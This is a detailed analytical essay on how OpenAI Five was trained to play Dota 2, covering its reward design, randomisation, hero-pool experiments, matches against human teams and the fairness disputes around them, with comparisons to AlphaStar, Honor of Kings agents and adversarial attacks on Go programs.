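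The win-or-lose test answers the strongest version of the objection, because PPO connected results with actions tens of minutes earlier well enough to produce a competent team. It does not show that PPO could have produced a superhuman team this way, since the rating of 155 is 99 points below that of the agent that beat OG, an enormous gap on this scale. The test also changed the horizon and the reward together. Training an agent with shaped rewards and a one-hour horizon would have shown how much of the slowdown came from the horizon alone.

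Other evidence suggests that the details of the shaped reward were not critical. OpenAI had given its one-on-one bot a special reward for creep blocking, the opening manoeuvre in which a hero slows down its own creeps. Later, a team member left an agent for two-against-two games training during a vacation, and it learned the manoeuvre without that reward. Another agent beat amateur teams in June 2018 even though it had trained with a bug that heavily penalised heroes for reaching level 25. Fixing this and several other bugs made learning faster.

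### Sharing rewards within the team

Berner and colleagues also tested team spirit, which sets how much heroes share their rewards. Below a rating of about 125, the agent learned fastest with a team spirit of 0, meaning each hero kept its own rewards. Settings of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and 0.5 was the best setting at ratings of 150 and 175.

A simple model shows why partial sharing is cheap. Suppose each hero's reward over the next few seconds varies randomly by about 1, independently of its teammates' rewards, and a good move adds 0.1 to the hero's own. Sharing dilutes the effect of the move and mixes in the teammates' random variation:

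| Team spirit | Effect of the move | Random variation | Tries needed, relative to no sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.076 | 0.77 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.63 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.036 | 0.48 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.45 | 5.0 |

In this model, a team spirit of 0.5 requires only about 10% more data, while full sharing requires five times as much. Heroes in the actual game fight together, so their rewards are not independent and the exact figures would differ. But the model fits OpenAI's result, because a moderate setting gives heroes some reason to help one another and adds little noise.

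Berner and colleagues expected a team spirit of 1 to be best later in training, but they did not test this. OpenAI Five ended at 1, while Rerun had reached only 0.8 when it overtook OpenAI Five, so complete reward sharing was not necessary for that level of play.

### Randomness in the policy and in the games

An agent can only learn from actions it tries, so PPO typically uses an entropy bonus to encourage varied actions. In OpenAI's tests of early training, its default weight of 0.01 worked best. A higher weight did much worse because the agent's actions became too random. Removing the bonus slowed learning but did not prevent it, so the agent must have had other sources of variety.

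One of these was self-play, in which the opponents kept changing. Another was the games themselves. Besides drawing random line-ups and varying the item lists, OpenAI randomised three things:

- **Starting state.** Heroes began with small random changes to their level, gold, speed, armour and other properties.
- **Roshan's health.** Roshan is a powerful neutral creature that waits in one place on the map. OpenAI set its health anywhere from zero to the normal value.

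- **Lanes.** Each hero's random lane assignment, with its penalty for straying, lasted until a randomly chosen time in the game.

Roshan is the clearest example of how this can help. An inexperienced agent that approaches a full-strength Roshan dies, and after enough deaths it learns to stay away, so it is no longer trying by the time its heroes are strong enough to win. If Roshan's health is sometimes close to zero, even weak heroes can kill it and collect the Aegis, which earned every hero on the team 5 points, nominally as much as winning the game. The network's input included how OpenAI had changed Roshan's health in each game, so it could learn when an attack was worthwhile and gradually take on stronger versions.

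Early experience with the one-on-one bot also encouraged OpenAI to randomise training. In March 2017, its first agent could beat other bots but became confused against people. OpenAI then varied the units' health, speed and starting level during training, and the agent began to beat people. Later, a test player found a way to win consistently, but started to lose after OpenAI added more variation. The agent was still training throughout, so these before-and-after observations do not separate the effect of variation from that of extra practice.

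OpenAI ran a controlled test of lane assignments and found little benefit. Berner and colleagues concluded that the assignments may not have been necessary. They report no such tests for Roshan's health, the starting state or the items, so the case for those design choices rests on plausible reasoning and the success of the whole system.

Randomizing items also had a drawback, because a team with altered versions of OpenAI's carefully designed item lists was probably weaker than a human team that had chosen different items for good reasons. The agent still played well against people who bought a wide variety of items.

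These results bear on OpenAI's June 2018 claim that existing algorithms could handle long games when they had "a reasonable way of exploring". OpenAI tested two explicit exploration aids separately. The entropy bonus was useful but not essential, and the lane assignments were of little use. Self-play and the shaped reward, which led an untrained agent step by step from killing creeps to destroying towers, probably helped exploration more.

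### More heroes

OpenAI also tested how much a larger pool of heroes would slow training. It trained agents with pools of different sizes, drawing random teams from the pool for every game. To compare the agents fairly, it rated all of them in games that used only the five heroes in the smallest pool.

The slowdown was modest, with an agent trained on a pool of 80 heroes learning at about 0.8 times the speed of one with the usual 17. Berner and colleagues estimated that it could reach a similarly high level with about 20% more training than Rerun, although a speed of 0.8 strictly means 25% more. They cautioned that the gap might widen later in training. The run with only five heroes did very badly for its first 4,000 versions, probably because of an instability that OpenAI did not investigate, so single runs can evidently be misleading.

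Results at full scale were less encouraging. When OpenAI tried training with up to 25 heroes, the new ones learned too slowly to reach professional level before the match against OG. Going from 5 to 18 heroes had caused very little slowdown, and OpenAI had expected the same from adding more.

The small test and the full-scale attempt measured different things. An agent trained with 80 heroes instead of the usual 17 had 4.7 times less practice with each of the five heroes used for the ratings, yet it learned nearly as fast. Most of what an agent learns early must therefore apply to every hero, such as how to move, kill creeps, retreat and attack towers. Professional play depends more on each hero's strengths and how it combines with others, and practice with one hero helps less in learning these for another. The number of possible line-ups also rises from 4.9 million with 17 heroes to 824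 million with 25.

The ratings covered only five heroes, so the test also could not have detected an agent that played the other 75 badly. At full scale, the difficulty was with the heroes OpenAI had added.

The order of training also differed. In the small test, the agent learned all its heroes together from the beginning, whereas at full scale OpenAI added the new heroes to the training of an agent that had already spent months mastering the old ones. OpenAI suggested that the new heroes might need more time to catch up, that the larger pool might require better matchmaking, or that the network might be too small. The slow progress therefore doesn't prove that an agent trained from scratch with 25 heroes would have failed.

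Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about judging long training runs by their first week. Other results from the project also changed as the agent improved. The best team spirit rose from 0 to 0.5 within the early runs, and larger batches became more useful. Hilton and colleagues found a similar problem when they fitted their scaling law to successive periods of training on the digit-labelling task. The fitted exponent for the amount of experience was considerably lower in the early and middle periods than in the late one, especially with short horizons. A forecast based on early training would therefore have understated how quickly performance would improve with more experience, whereas OpenAI's forecast for heroes was too optimistic.

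The horizon experiment avoided some of this uncertainty by starting from a skilled agent. OpenAI could have tested the hero pool similarly, by giving a trained agent a few new heroes and rating it separately on the old and new ones. That test, together with a longer run training on all 25 heroes from scratch, would have shown whether the number of heroes or adding them late caused the problem.

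## Matches against people and what they show

OpenAI's TrueSkill ratings came from games between its own agents, so they could not show how OpenAI Five would fare against people. To find out, OpenAI arranged matches against increasingly strong human teams. Berner and colleagues list these results from August 2018 onward:

| Date | Opponent | Result for OpenAI Five | Game version | Line-ups and special rules |
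|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | 7.16 | Two drafted, one picked by the audience; multiple couriers |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | 7.16 | Drafted; multiple couriers |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming (The International) | 0–1 | 7.19 | Pre-set |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese stars (The International) | 0–1 | 7.19 | Pre-set |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | 7.19 | Two pre-set, one drafted |
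| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | 7.19 and 7.20 | One pre-set, one drafted, two mirror matches |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | 7.20d | Two drafted, one "reverse drafted" |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | 7.21d | Drafted |

In a mirror match, both teams play the same five heroes. The paper doesn't define "reverse drafted", but the term probably means the two sides swapped line-ups after the draft.

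OpenAI Five lost five of its first eight games and then won twelve in a row. OpenAI announced the three private series as 2–0 wins, and Irpan (2019) reports the same scores in *OpenAI Finals*, but the paper's list adds four more wins. If OpenAI Five had the same chance of winning each of the twelve games, that chance was probably at least 78%, because a weaker team would win twelve straight less than 5% of the time. By the same calculation, the two wins in the famous final against OG are compatible with a chance as low as 22%. The private matches are therefore better evidence of OpenAI Five's strength than the final is. However, the opponents differed in strength, and the agent kept training between matches.

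Five of the twelve wins came with pre-set or identical line-ups, so OpenAI's drafting program can't explain those.

### The defeats of 2018

OpenAI Five won seven games up to The International, including four against internal and audience teams in June, and none lasted longer than 32 minutes. All five of its defeats lasted longer than 35 minutes. This fits the style Berner and colleagues describe, in which the agent sought large group fights early instead of collecting resources for later. It won quickly when it took an early lead but had no way to recover once it fell behind.

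The first game against the commentators was one of the quick wins. After ten minutes OpenAI Five led by 13 kills to 4, according to PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, and the human team surrendered at 21 minutes. OpenAI placed the human players at the 99.95th percentile, and four of the five had played professionally. In the third game, after the audience had picked a bad line-up for it, OpenAI Five raised its estimated chance of winning from 2.9% to 17% at one point before losing.

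Team Secret surrendered its first game after 17 minutes, then won the next two in 49 and 39 minutes. The professionals may have learned from the first game how to survive the early attacks, though three games are too few to be sure.

At The International, OpenAI Five faced better opponents under less familiar rules. paiN Gaming was one of the 18 best teams in the world by OpenAI's account, and its players had won an average of $350,000 each. paiN started strongly, OpenAI Five regained some ground, and paiN then won through a series of coordinated attacks on the agent's buildings. The other opponents were Chinese players who had won about $1 million each on average, three of whom had once been teammates. OpenAI said its agent had kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games.

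OpenAI had been removing restrictions throughout the summer. In June, both teams had to use the same five heroes, and nobody could place wards, fight Roshan or become invisible. By 5 August, OpenAI had lifted these restrictions and expanded the pool to 18 heroes. Each team still had five invulnerable couriers, which OpenAI replaced with a single mortal one just before The International. It called the invulnerable couriers the last major departure from what most professionals considered real Dota, although about 100 heroes were still missing. OpenAI gave the agent the Bottle, a refillable healing item, in October and Divine Rapier in November. It later dropped the hero Lich, whose abilities had changed in version 7.20, leaving 17 heroes.

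In October, OpenAI Five beat Team Lithium in two games that each lasted more than 48 minutes, its first wins in long games. Its play had also begun to change by then. Over the course of training, it started to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes, as human teams do, and to avoid fights when it was behind. After the OG match, gwern still wondered whether the agent played much worse when it was losing, because OG had never put it far enough behind to find out. The Lithium games make a general weakness in long games less likely, but their length alone doesn't show whether OpenAI Five ever had to come from behind.

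### Drafting and prediction against OG

OpenAI Five's network had an extra output that estimated its chance of winning, and OpenAI's drafting program chose heroes by comparing these estimates. Before the first game against OG, the estimate was 52.8%. It rose to 65.1% as soon as OG picked its first hero. By the same estimates, OG's next two picks weakened its position further, and its last two were the best available.

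The network learned these win probabilities from self-play, so 65% means the chance of winning if copies of OpenAI Five played both line-ups. The estimates therefore depend on both a hero's strength and how well OpenAI Five plays it. For example, the agent rated Earthshaker low because it handled the geometry of Fissure, a spell that raises a wall of rock, poorly. Riki was one of the OG picks it rated as optimal, but people play that hero very differently from how OpenAI Five did.

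Some of its estimates matched human opinion. It rated the hero Sniper highly, and it gave Radiant, the team that starts in one corner of the map, a 53–54% chance of winning before anyone had picked a hero. Dota players had long believed that Radiant has an advantage.

Drafting probably helped OpenAI Five against OG, but not decisively. According to gwern, OpenAI Five's estimate of its chance of winning after the draft was about 70% in the first game and 60% in the second. By that measure OG drafted better in the second game, but it lost in 21 minutes, compared with 38 in the first.

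OpenAI Five continued to estimate its chance of winning during play. About five minutes into the first game, OG killed three of OpenAI Five's heroes in quick succession and the estimate dropped. At around 18 minutes, OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes and gathered in the middle lane, and the estimate was 95%.

OpenAI Five's estimates of its chances of winning had a mixed record against other human teams. Before the three games against the commentators, the estimates were 95%, 76.2% and 2.9%, and OpenAI Five won the first two and lost the third. Human observers had thought the line-ups in the first game were about even. At The International, OpenAI Five lost both games after estimating for a long time that its chances were good. An estimate that is accurate in self-play can be too optimistic against people who know how to use a late advantage.

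Berner and colleagues also trained outputs to predict whether each hero would soon help destroy a particular building. In the first OG game, two of OpenAI Five's heroes attacked a tower in the bottom lane, and the predictions for them rose. OG's heroes chased them away, the predictions fell to zero, and creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later without them. In another attack, the outputs predicted that all five heroes would help destroy a tower in the middle lane. Just before it fell, several of OG's heroes arrived. Most of OpenAI Five's heroes went after them, and the predictions for those heroes dropped.

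The outputs tracked each hero's own involvement and changed sensibly when events disrupted an attack, but these too could be good forecasts rather than plans. A stronger test, which OpenAI did not publish, would change the memory state that these outputs are computed from and see whether the heroes then attacked a different building.

OpenAI Five also paid to revive dead heroes early in the game, which human teams rarely do in tournaments. Irpan was unsure whether this was a useful discovery or just odd play. According to Player.One, Greg Brockman said it happened because AI generally favours short-term gains.

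### The dispute over fairness

In 2018, Inverse wrote that OpenAI's system would have no chance against coordinated professionals in a tournament, because it had been "training on easy mode". OpenAI Five later beat several professional teams, but the conditions of those games remained disputed.

The small hero pool drew the most serious criticism. Seventeen heroes allow 4.9 million pairings of two teams, while all 117 allow about 22 million billion, so the restricted game covers roughly one pairing in 4.6 billion. Irpan found the restriction disappointing because people could learn nothing from the agent about the missing heroes, and its strategies might not carry over to the full game. He also noted that the drafting program relied on evaluating every pairing in advance, which is impossible with the full pool.

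Although both teams played under the same restriction, the professionals had spent years preparing for the full game, while OpenAI Five had trained only on the restricted one. A commenter in gwern's discussion of the match argued that professional teams had little reason to practise a 17-hero game unless someone offered a large prize. The commenter also thought OG had not played very seriously.

Another commenter pointed out that the pool suited OpenAI Five's style. The usual answer to a team that attacks in a group is split-pushing, in which mobile heroes avoid the group and destroy undefended buildings elsewhere. The heroes best suited to this were not in the pool. gwern rejected the claim that the method could never handle all the heroes, and compared it to earlier predictions that PPO would never get from one hero to five. OpenAI had kept the pool small because the system learned new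 heroes too slowly, so the match against OG did not show whether the method could handle the full game.

OpenAI also banned items and effects that let one player control several units, such as Manta Style, which creates copies of a hero. It cited engineering complexity. The ban probably limited split-pushing too, since extra units can attack one lane while the hero is in another.

Critics also objected to the agent's direct access to game data. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* (2019) calls this a somewhat controversial decision, because the agent didn't have to search the map or judge an enemy's health and distance by eye. Berner and colleagues reply that they took care to include only information available to human players, and that the agent lacked some details people can see. They concede that it saw all of its information at once, but don't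 believe this seriously biased the comparison. They offer no experiment that tests this directly, such as restricting each hero's input to what fits on one screen.

OpenAI removed the unexplained "cheating" observations on 18 August 2018. The agent beat the commentators and Team Secret before that date, so it may have had information in those matches that its opponents lacked. Its twelve later wins all came after the removal.

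The scripts that bought items for OpenAI Five are harder to count as an unfair advantage. They gave the agent sensible purchases designed by humans, so it never had to learn what to buy, but they also kept it from adapting its items to the opponent. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* (2019), Brockman called the scripted parts a clear weakness that more training would not fix.

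In June 2018 the agent's reaction time was 80 milliseconds, far faster than a person's. OpenAI raised it to 200 milliseconds before the August matches and said it saw no evidence that this changed the agent's play, explaining that the agent's strength came more from teamwork than from reflexes. OpenAI published no win rates for the two settings.

The final agent took 217 milliseconds on average to react. Because it received observations only every four frames and acted on them four frames later, the delay varied between five and eight frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds. In laboratory tests, people take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see, and they probably take longer during a Dota game.

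The remaining gap in average speed is about one frame, but OpenAI Five was more consistent. Its reaction time did not depend on what was happening in the game, whereas people react more slowly when they are looking elsewhere or don't expect an attack. Its five heroes also received almost the same information simultaneously, without having to tell one another about it. Irpan thought the agent's play against OG no longer looked impossible for a human and resembled that of a person with excellent mechanical skill. That is a fair description of how it looked, but the agent could play at this level in every fight without getting tired or distracted.

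### The public Arena

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five, in an event called the Arena, to see whether people could find a reliable way to beat the agent. Visitors to The International in 2017 had played over 1,000 games against the earlier one-on-one bot, and OpenAI reported several strategies that had beaten it. In one, the player kept luring the bot's creeps away as they entered the lane, until dozens were following the player. Before the Arena opened, Irpan predicted that somebody would find a similar trick against the five-player agent.

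OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. This counts 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, often right after a draft that had gone badly. Without them, the record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses:

$$\frac{4{,}075}{4{,}075+42}\approx99.0\%$$

GamesBeat combines the two counts, reporting 4,075 wins but a 99.4% win rate. The difference hardly matters because the agent would probably have won most of the abandoned games.

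It took 459 games and just over six hours before anyone beat OpenAI Five. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, was the first to win, in a 45-minute game. In total, 29 teams won at least one game. These teams won only 24% of their games, even though their players had an average matchmaking rating of 6,500, according to GamesBeat. OpenAI put a rating of 5,000 at about the 95th percentile of players.

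Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team beat OpenAI Five ten times. The other 28 winning teams had 32 wins between them, so nearly all won just once.

The ten-win team used split-pushing. According to ONE Esports, its players spread out over the three lanes and avoided group fights with the agent's heroes. They also killed OpenAI Five's creeps before they reached the human base. Buildings in Dota take much less damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so even five strong heroes struggled to destroy any. The human players used invisibility to escape, or to attack a building and run away. They bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and once OpenAI Five's ancient was exposed, they destroyed it before the agent's heroes returned to defend it.

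The plan targeted weaknesses that critics had already suspected, and it worked even without the heroes best suited to split-pushing. OpenAI Five had trained against versions of itself that tended to fight in groups, so it may seldom have met a team that avoided fights.

The agent didn't learn from the games it played during the event, so a team that found a winning pattern could repeat it. Players also shared what they found on Reddit and Discord. Brockman concluded that nobody had discovered the kind of easy exploit that defeats hand-programmed bots. That seems right, because the winning strategy took great skill to carry out and only one team repeated it at length. He also concluded that the agent could at least learn to handle invisibility. This is plausible, but OpenAI switched the agent off the next day and never showed that further training fixed the weakness.

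### What "superhuman" means here

Berner and colleagues call OpenAI Five's performance superhuman. That could mean that it beats the best human team in a short series, that it beats nearly everyone, or that it keeps winning against people who study it. The evidence for each of these claims is quite different.

OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, in a short series. OG was no longer the strongest team by then, and Irpan cites a ranking that put it 11th. Irpan didn't think this mattered, because such systems had mostly just needed more training to go from semi-professional to professional level. The run of twelve wins supports that view, but OpenAI Five never had a rematch with Team Secret, which had beaten it in August and which Irpan counted among the top teams.

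The Arena results show that OpenAI Five could beat nearly everyone, at least in the 17-hero game. But most of its opponents there were far below professional level, so the 99% win rate doesn't show how often it would have beaten the best players.

The evidence that OpenAI Five could resist players who studied it is weak. After the final, OG's captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, said his team would surely win at least one of five further games, and he expected it to start winning "very very reliably" over 50. He thought the agent had exploitable flaws in how it dealt with vision, meaning which parts of the map each team can see. Nobody tested this claim with OG, but the team that won ten games did roughly what N0tail described. ONE Esports reports that those wins were consecutive. A team with less than a 74% chance of winning each game would win ten straight less than 5% of the time, so this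 team was probably the favourite by the end, even allowing for the streak being its best run of games.

gwern had written before the Arena that if the world's Dota players could not drag the agent into a long game or trick it, one could safely conclude that it was very good. By that standard it fell slightly short. It had a hole in its play that most strong teams failed to exploit in four days, and nobody knows how many would have managed it in a month.

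### Exploiting a frozen opponent

Game-playing programs can have such weaknesses even when no human can beat them in ordinary play. In 2019, a commenter in gwern's discussion contrasted Dota with Go, where people had found no flaws in AlphaGo, and suggested that AlphaGo's tree search was the reason. Later work on Go showed that search does not guarantee such robustness.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by self-play and also searches ahead. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could easily beat the attacker. Its best-known method gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures them. KataGo doesn't detect the threat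 until it is too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, learned the method and used it to beat Go programs without a computer's help.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues then tried to repair the weakness. They trained the program on hand-made examples of the attack, trained it over repeated rounds against new attackers, and tried a different kind of network. These defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same ring.

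An earlier study is closer to OpenAI's method. In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave, Michael Dennis and colleagues used PPO to train opponents for the simulated fighters and runners that Bansal and colleagues had produced by self-play. In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker. The new blocker crumpled to the floor, and the runner usually fell over too. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner almost always won. It had learned to react to blockers that stood up and fought, and a blocker unlike any of these disrupted its movement.

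The ten-win team's tactics resemble these attacks because they created situations that the agent had rarely faced in training. But unlike the crumpled blocker, which needed no skill, the team had to be very good at Dota. Nobody has reported training a program to exploit OpenAI Five. Such a program would probably have found more weaknesses than players did in four days, because it could have played millions of games against the same frozen agent. Playing 20% of training games against past versions helps the agent remember how to beat old strategies, but it can't prepare the agent for strategies that none of those versions used.

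### Skill, practice and generality

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into skill at new tasks. On this view, skill at a single task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach any level of it with unlimited training data or hand-coded knowledge. Chollet uses OpenAI Five as an example. It trained on 45,000 years of play in a small part of the game, and players who were not champions found ways to beat it within days.

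The amount of practice does fit the argument. At 45 minutes a game, 45,000 years is about 530 million games. Seventeen heroes make 6,188 different teams of five, so OpenAI Five must have played each one well over 100,000 times. All 117 heroes make 168 million teams, and the same number of games would have covered each about six times. Human professionals regularly play with line-ups they have never used. According to GamesBeat, the Arena games added up to 10.7 years of play, an amount that self-play training produced every 12 minutes, and the most persistent human spent nearly 30 hours against the agent.

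That comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI Five, because the people who beat it already had thousands of hours of Dota experience and could adapt, which the agent could not. The hero-pool experiment also shows that OpenAI's method did not depend on practising every line-up. The agent trained on 80 heroes could have met only a fraction of the 24 million possible teams, yet it learned about 80% as fast as the one trained on 17. But the experiment covered only early training, and Chollet's point is more about new tasks than new combinations within one task.

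Playing with human teammates differed more from OpenAI Five's training, in which copies of the same network had always controlled its whole team. OpenAI had considered a mixed match for The International in 2018 but assumed that it would need special training. At the event with OG, it tried a mixed match without that training. The commentators Sheever and Blitz played on one side and Capitalist and ODPixel on the other, and copies of OpenAI Five controlled the remaining heroes. Sheever recalled a computer-controlled teammate that died trying to help her, and said that "he believed in me". OpenAI reported that its testers felt supported and found the games fun. gwern found the match dull and, after an hour, embarrassing for the humans.

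People played 35,466 cooperative games in the Arena, nearly five times the number of competitive ones. The agent's ability to play with people is an example of generalisation, though its design made this easier. Each copy of the network observed what its teammates' heroes were doing, whoever controlled them. The copies normally also pooled part of their processed observations, and OpenAI did not explain how it handled this when a human took one of the positions. To the network, a human teammate could resemble a copy of itself playing badly, which was common in early training.

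OpenAI published no win rates for mixed teams, so it is unclear how well the agent adapted to its human partners, if at all. Comparing mixed teams with all-human teams of the same skill would have shown how much the agent added. Having it play several games with the same partner, with and without its memory of earlier games, would have tested whether it could learn that person's habits.

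## How other game-playing systems compare

Other teams have used self-play to train agents for complicated games, but with different algorithms, opponents and data than OpenAI used. The systems also differ in game, hardware and year, so comparing them can't measure how much any one ingredient contributed, though it can show that an ingredient isn't always necessary when some system succeeded without it.

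Five systems are especially useful to compare with OpenAI Five. DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players gather resources and command armies in real time. Tencent's agents play Honor of Kings, a five-against-five game much like Dota 2. DeepMind also built DeepNash, which plays Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the ranks of each other's pieces. Ataraxos, from researchers at four American universities, plays Stratego too. Average Joe, from researchers in Prague, plays Generals.io, an online game in which armies spread across a grid under fog of war.

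| System | Algorithm | Training opponents | Human game data | Search during play | Compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five (2019) | PPO | Itself, plus past versions | Item purchase frequencies | None (drafting only) | 770 petaflop/s-days | Beat the world champions 2–0 with 17 heroes |
| AlphaStar (2019) | Actor-critic with off-policy corrections | League with specialised opponents | Replays to imitate | None | Similar to OpenAI Five | Top 0.2% of ranked players |
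| Honor of Kings agents (2020) | Modified PPO | Self-play in stages | Used to choose line-ups | None (drafting only) | Hundreds of GPUs | Beat professionals with 40 heroes |
| DeepNash (2022) | Regularised policy gradient | Itself | None | None | 1,024 chips for 2–3 months | Top three on the largest Stratego site |
| Ataraxos (2025) | Regularised policy gradient | Itself | None | Yes | 16 GPUs for a week, 4 for four days | Beat a four-time world champion 15–1, with 4 draws |
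| Average Joe (2026) | PPO | Itself | None | None | 4 GPUs for a week | First on the public ladder for ten weeks |

### AlphaStar

In December 2018, AlphaStar beat the professional StarCraft II player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. That version could see everything visible on the map at once, as OpenAI Five could. DeepMind quickly retrained AlphaStar to look through the game's camera, and it lost the rematch. The later version that Google DeepMind (2019) describes used the camera, had stricter limits on how often it could act, and played all three of the game's factions on the official server, where it ranked above 99.8% of human players. AlphaStar met some of the objections that critics raised against OpenAI Five, but unlike OpenAI Five it didn't beat the world champion, so the two results are hard to rank.

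Like PPO, AlphaStar's algorithm trained a policy and a value function together. It differed mainly in how it handled old data. An off-policy correction weights each recorded action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the version that played the game, and multiplies these ratios together to weight what happened afterwards. If the current policy is 20% less likely to take each of the next five actions, everything after them counts for 0.8⁵, or about a third, because the current policy would often have done something else.

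The advantage estimates in ordinary PPO don't correct for old data, so OpenAI had to keep its data fresh, while DeepMind corrected for old data mathematically. Both approaches supported training on a similar scale. Berner and colleagues wrote that other recent systems, including AlphaStar, had matched or slightly exceeded the scale of OpenAI Five.

AlphaStar's value function also received information that its policy could not have. During training it observed the game from both players' sides. The example of the hero and the nearly dead creep shows why this helps. A value function that can't see into the fog always predicts 0.075 there, while one that can see predicts 0.2 when the fog is empty and −0.3 when an enemy is waiting. Stepping forward then has these advantages:

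| | Reward | Advantage, fog hidden | Advantage, fog visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enemy (75%) | 0.4 | +0.325 | +0.2 |
| Enemy waiting (25%) | −0.6 | −0.675 | −0.3 |
| Average | 0.15 | +0.075 | +0.075 |
| Typical variation | | 0.43 | 0.22 |

Letting the value function see hidden information during training leaves the average policy update unchanged but can make the advantage estimates less noisy. If their standard deviation halves, the policy needs only a quarter as many samples. The agent doesn't use the value function to choose its moves, so it has no access to hidden information in a real match. In OpenAI Five, the value function shared a memory layer with the policy and saw only what the team could see, so the system may have used more training data than it needed.

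AlphaStar's league added opponents trained to find weaknesses. The main agents trained to beat every opponent. Main exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole population. An exploiter didn't have to be a good all-round player, just as the team that beat OpenAI Five ten times didn't have to win group fights. OpenAI Five's pool of past versions contained no opponent like this. But exploiters didn't remove every weakness. One professional reported that AlphaStar had lost to an unusual army made up only of flying units.

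The agents in the league began by imitating human games. David Silver, who co-led the project at DeepMind, said this was necessary to solve the exploration problem, since finding good strategies from scratch would be like looking for a needle in a haystack. OpenAI Five used a shaped reward and randomised games for a similar purpose, so it also relied on human knowledge, but through the design of the task instead of examples of play.

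### Honor of Kings

Tencent's agents are the most similar to OpenAI Five. They controlled five heroes in a game with lanes, towers, creeps and fog of war, and learned by self-play using a form of PPO. Their training system was also similar. GamesBeat describes four modules: servers that play the games and choose the actions, a dispatcher that collects the data, a memory pool that stores it and a learner that updates the network.

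Tencent changed PPO's objective to cope with old data. PPO's ordinary objective has no lower limit when an action turns out badly and its probability has risen. If the probability of such an action has gone from 0.10 to 0.60 since an older version of the policy played it, the ratio is 6, and with an advantage of −1 the term is −6. A few samples like this can dominate a batch. Tencent therefore added a second clip for negative advantages:

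$$\max\left(\min\left(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_t\right),\ c\,\hat A_t\right)$$

With *c* = 3, the term can't fall below −3, and a sample beyond that point has no effect on the update. PPO takes a minimum so that an update can reverse a shift in the wrong direction, but the second clip prevents this when the ratio is extreme. This tradeoff is sensible when extreme ratios come mainly from stale data.

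The hero pool is the more important difference. OpenAI had trouble expanding its pool from 17 heroes to 25, while Tencent's researchers reported in 2020 that they had trained agents to beat professionals with a pool of 40. Forty heroes allow about 214 billion pairings of two teams, roughly 44,000 times as many as 17 do.

"Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes a system for the game Honor of Kings that was trained in stages. Separate networks first learned to play a few fixed line-ups each. A single network was then trained to imitate them all, a step known as distillation, and continued training by self-play with random line-ups. The paper reports that this worked faster than using random line-ups from the beginning. For drafting, OpenAI had evaluated every possible pairing of line-ups in advance. This system used tree search instead, because its 214 billion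 pairings were too many to evaluate that way.

Tencent's success with 40 heroes in Honor of Kings is stronger evidence that PPO can handle many heroes than anything OpenAI published. It also suggests that OpenAI's difficulty came from how it added heroes. But Honor of Kings is a mobile game with shorter matches, and its heroes may be easier to learn, so the same method might still struggle with Dota 2's 117.

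### PPO against specialised methods

Controlled studies give clearer evidence about the algorithm, though in much smaller games. Yu and colleagues (2022) tested PPO in four sets of cooperative games, including ones where agents control squads of StarCraft units, play football, or play Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. With modest tuning, PPO matched or beat methods designed for teams, most of which reuse old data heavily. They advised making few passes over each batch and keeping the updates small, which resembles what OpenAI found in Dota. They also recommended giving the value function information about the whole game, as AlphaStar did.

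MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* describes a long-held assumption that algorithms based on game theory would clearly outperform policy-gradient methods such as PPO in competitive games with hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues tested this assumption on five games: a version of liar's dice, and four versions of noughts and crosses or the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves.

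Their measure, exploitability, averages a perfect opponent's score over both sides of the game:

$$\text{expl}(\pi)=\frac{\max_{\pi_1'}J(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}J(\pi_1,\pi_2')}{2}$$

Here *J* is the first player's average score, and the primes mark the perfect opponent's policies. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1. A player who chooses rock half the time and each other move a quarter of the time has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always chooses paper wins 50% of the time and loses 25%. A player who chooses all three moves equally often has an exploitability of zero. A pair of policies with zero exploitability is a **Nash equilibrium**, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own policy.

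Rudolph and colleagues expected policy gradients to win, so they designed the study to limit their own influence on the result. They took most of the code from existing libraries and gave each of seven algorithms the same tuning budget of 50 random settings per game, with three runs of each setting. They then ran the best five settings for each algorithm in each game ten more times with new random seeds. They reported all 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 final runs.

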